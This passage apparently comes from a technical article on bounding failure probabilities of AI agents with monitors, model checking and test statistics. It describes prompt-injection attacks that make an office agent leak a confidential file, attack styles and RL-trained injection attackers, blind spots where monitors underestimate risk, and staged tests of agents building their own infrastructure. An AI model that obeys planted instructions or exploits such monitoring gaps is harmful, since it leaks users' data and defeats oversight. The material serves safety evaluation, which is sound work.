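The extra count in step 3 is not a sound safety margin. If a state has four possible successors and none of 10,000 visits has led to failure, the chain gives failure a probability of 1/10,004, while the 95% upper confidence limit is about three times as high.

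The theorem guarantees that, with enough runs, the learned chain's probability of staying safe is within ε of the true chain's, with confidence 1−δ. The required number of visits to each state depends on a factor that measures how much small errors in single transitions grow over a long run. For autonomous driving, where the abstract state rarely changes from one moment to the next, this factor is about 10 million to 100 million. With 16 abstract states, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, even the lower figure would require at least 10^17 visits to each state.

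Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore switch to plain frequencies for driving and to a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored property. They learned each driving model from 30 runs, which they say is well below what formal certification needs. With 30 independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.25 for a single probability at 95% confidence.

The monitor can still be useful in practice. In a driving simulator, at a threshold that caused no false alarms, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead. In household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, its warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. Stopping the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. These results were measured on the agent and monitor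 together, and they don't depend on the theorem. A developer who wants a failure bound for the combined system should test it with the monitor on, because the warnings change the agent's behaviour and the chain describes the agent without them.

### When two contexts share one state

The theorem compares the learned chain with a true Markov chain over the same abstract states. The true chain exists only if the abstract state contains everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the office agent's abstract state "has read a message" covers both ordinary messages and messages with a planted instruction. The agent obeys 40% of planted instructions, and when it does, it sends the file.

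| Context | Test episodes | Leaks | True leak probability | Learned chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 9,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Planted instruction | 500 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The chain has one entry for both contexts, 200/10,000 = 0.02, which is correct for this mix of mail. But if an attacker plants an instruction in every message, the probability of a leak is 0.4, twenty times the chain's value. A monitor that raises an alarm at a risk of 0.1 would not raise one for any of these messages.

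Merging contexts can also produce an underestimate even for the same mix of episodes as in the test. Suppose every episode has two steps. The agent always opens the file in the first step, and in the second it leaks the file with probability 0.4 and otherwise finishes safely. The abstract state "working" covers both steps. In 1,000 episodes, the chain's data contain 2,000 transitions from this state, of which 1,000 lead back to it, 400 to a leak and 600 to a safe finish. The learned chain therefore puts the probability of a leak within two steps at 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, while the true value is 0.4. Without a deadline, the chain would give the correct 0.4, because it allows episodes longer than two steps and leaks in those would also count.

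Adding a predicate for "the context contains a planted instruction" corrects the first example, if a program can detect planted instructions reliably. Adding one for "the file is open" corrects the second. The developer has to know which difference matters before adding a predicate for it. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) automatically extracts small state machines from recorded runs in milliseconds and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. These machines record which step directly followed which, so contexts that differ only in earlier events can still share a state.

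### Following the token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a tester who can access these probabilities can calculate with them directly instead of estimating frequencies from samples. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) do this in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* by building a tree of possible outputs for a given input. They follow every token with a probability of at least 0.5% and assign the remaining probability to a "pruned" state. They also prune any path whose total probability falls below 0.01% and cut off outputs after 20 tokens.

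Every path that remains in the tree is a real output with its exact probability. Nobody knows what the pruned outputs would have looked like, so the bound assumes the worst about them:

retained failures ≤ true failure probability ≤ retained failures + pruned and cut-off probability.

If 0.4% of the probability leads to retained failures and 2.6% is pruned or cut off, the true failure probability is between 0.4% and 3%. The interval has no confidence level because the method doesn't sample.

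Spieker and colleagues tested a small model that plans manufacturing steps for machine parts. The failure was a plan with its steps in the wrong order, such as polishing a part before shaping it. All the versions below had practically perfect accuracy on the usual test, which looks only at the most probable output:

| Share of data used for training | Test accuracy | Average probability pruned |
|---|---|---|
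| 10% | 99.7% | 15.5% |
| 15% | 100% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 2.6% |

None of the retained plans from these four versions had the wrong order. The average failure probability of the best version is therefore between 0 and 2.6%. Spieker and colleagues warn that finding no violation among the retained outputs doesn't rule one out. On a sample of 50 inputs, five rounds of expanding the most important pruned branches reduced the best version's median pruned probability from 2.7% to 2.1%.

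This planning model accepts only 7,840 inputs. A tester could calculate the upper bound for each and take the highest, which would cover every adversary who chooses the input. This is impossible for an agent that reads free text.

Long outputs are the other difficulty. If a model loses 2.6% of its probability over 20 tokens and continues at the same rate, it will have lost 73% after 1,000 tokens, which would make the interval too wide to use. An agent can easily produce more than 1,000 tokens in one episode. The calculation also takes longer for larger models. For a model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas, building the tree took an average of 485 seconds per input, and checking it took another 43 seconds. The tree would also have to include an agent's tool results, either with known probabilities or as choices of the adversary.

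| | AgentGuard | ProbGuard | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | MDP over states defined by hand | Markov chain over predicates | tree of outputs for one input |
| Main assumption | future tool results resemble observed ones | the predicates capture everything that affects the next step | access to exact token probabilities |
| Error bound | none | sampling error, if there are enough runs | pruned and cut-off probability |
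| What the result concerns | the observed distribution | the abstraction | the language model itself, for that input |

### Prompt distributions and trained attackers

Other methods sample prompts from a specified distribution. *Lumos* (2025) presents a programming language for describing such distributions, draws independent prompts from them and computes Clopper-Pearson confidence limits. These limits apply only to the distribution the tester specified. A dangerous prompt that appears once in a million draws hardly affects them, but an attacker who knows the prompt can use it every time.

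*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* computes a lower limit on the agent's probability of failure, rather than an upper one. It derives this from an upper limit on the probability of success, estimated from 1,000 trials in which misleading tools compete with the right one. Because it is a lower limit on failure, it also holds for the worst case if the adversary may offer such tools and the judge's verdicts are correct.

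An upper limit on the failure probability depends heavily on the choice of attacker. *LongPIBench* (2026) tried six fixed styles of prompt injection on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model that was summarising email. Without an attack, the model did what the attacker wanted in 2% of cases. Five of the styles raised this to between 34% and 41%, and the sixth, which pretends to speak with authority, raised it to 79%. Testing only the first five would have underestimated the risk by almost half.

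Training can find attacks that nobody would write by hand, but an injection either succeeds or fails, so an attacker that always fails at first has nothing to learn from. *Learning to Inject* (2026) solves this by comparing each new candidate with the best one so far and using the comparison as a graded reward for reinforcement learning. The paper tested the resulting attacks on AgentDojo with seven commercial models, and they also worked on unseen tasks and other model families. A tester can therefore train an attacker on one model and use it against another that limits the number of queries.

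Some published success rates cover several attempts rather than a single episode. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also reports the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If each of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 0.05, this share is about 40%. That figure is relevant if the attacker can keep trying, but a bound for one episode must use the per-attempt probability of 0.05.

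### A claim from 3,000 clean episodes

Suppose the developer of the office agent trains an attacker that writes the incoming mail, then freezes both the attacker and the agent. Each test episode starts from the same saved sandbox, with a task drawn at random from a list of 100, and ends after at most 50 tool calls. A program checks the outgoing mail for the confidential file. The developer decides in advance to run 3,000 new episodes, and the file doesn't leak in any of them.

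The zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 0.000998 at 95% confidence and 0.00153 at 99%. The strongest sentence that the test supports is:

> With 95% confidence, the probability is at most 0.1% that this version of the agent sends the confidential file to an outside address within 50 tool calls when it starts from this sandbox with a random task from this list and faces this attacker.

Each of the following sentences claims more, and each could be false even though the supported one is true:

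| Stronger sentence | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| No attacker causes a leak with probability above 0.1%. | A phrase that this attacker never found makes the agent send the file every time. |
| For each task, the leak probability is at most 0.1%. | One of the 100 tasks leads to a leak in 9.9% of its episodes, and the others never do. |
| The agent leaks the file within 100 calls with probability at most 0.2%. | After 60 calls, the software cuts the system instructions from the context to save space. |
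| The agent does harm in at most 0.1% of episodes. | It deletes important mail, which the monitor doesn't check. |
| The next version of the model is at least as safe. | The new version follows instructions more readily, including planted ones. |

Training more attackers extends the claim only a little. If the developer trains ten and sees no leak in 3,000 new episodes against each, dividing the permitted error among the ten tests gives a limit of 0.18% that holds for all ten. The limit also holds for an attacker who picks one of the ten at random before each episode, but not for one who picks the most suitable after seeing the task, because each limit applies to an average over tasks. It also doesn't cover an eleventh attacker, who may be much stronger, as the Go programs showed.

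### Testing one stage at a time

If a failure requires several stages in a fixed order, a tester can start the agent at the beginning of each stage and test the stages separately. Developers use this method to test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a test proves if the agent never completes a stage.

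Their example comes from a published evaluation of Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, in which each model failed all ten runs at each of four stages. If p₁ to p₄ are a model's success probabilities at the stages, its 40 failed runs show with 97.5% confidence that the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is at most 0.00006. Establishing the same limit by testing the whole task would take about 61,000 runs without a success.

A deployed agent may make many attempts, and the risk depends on what it loses when an attempt fails. If every failed attempt sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The sequence can start at any of B−3 points in B attempts, so the agent completes the task with probability at most (B−3) · p₁p₂p₃p₄. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps every stage it has completed, the same 40 runs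 guarantee a risk below 1% for only 10 attempts. An agent that saves its files and notes between attempts is closer to this second case.

The calculation assumes that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of completing a stage is no higher than the chance measured from the prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this assumption. A hidden common cause can violate it. For example, a random factor fixed at the start of each run might let the agent complete either every stage or none. The probability of completing all four stages would then equal the probability of completing one, and the upper bound from the 40 runs would be 0.088 instead of 0.00006.
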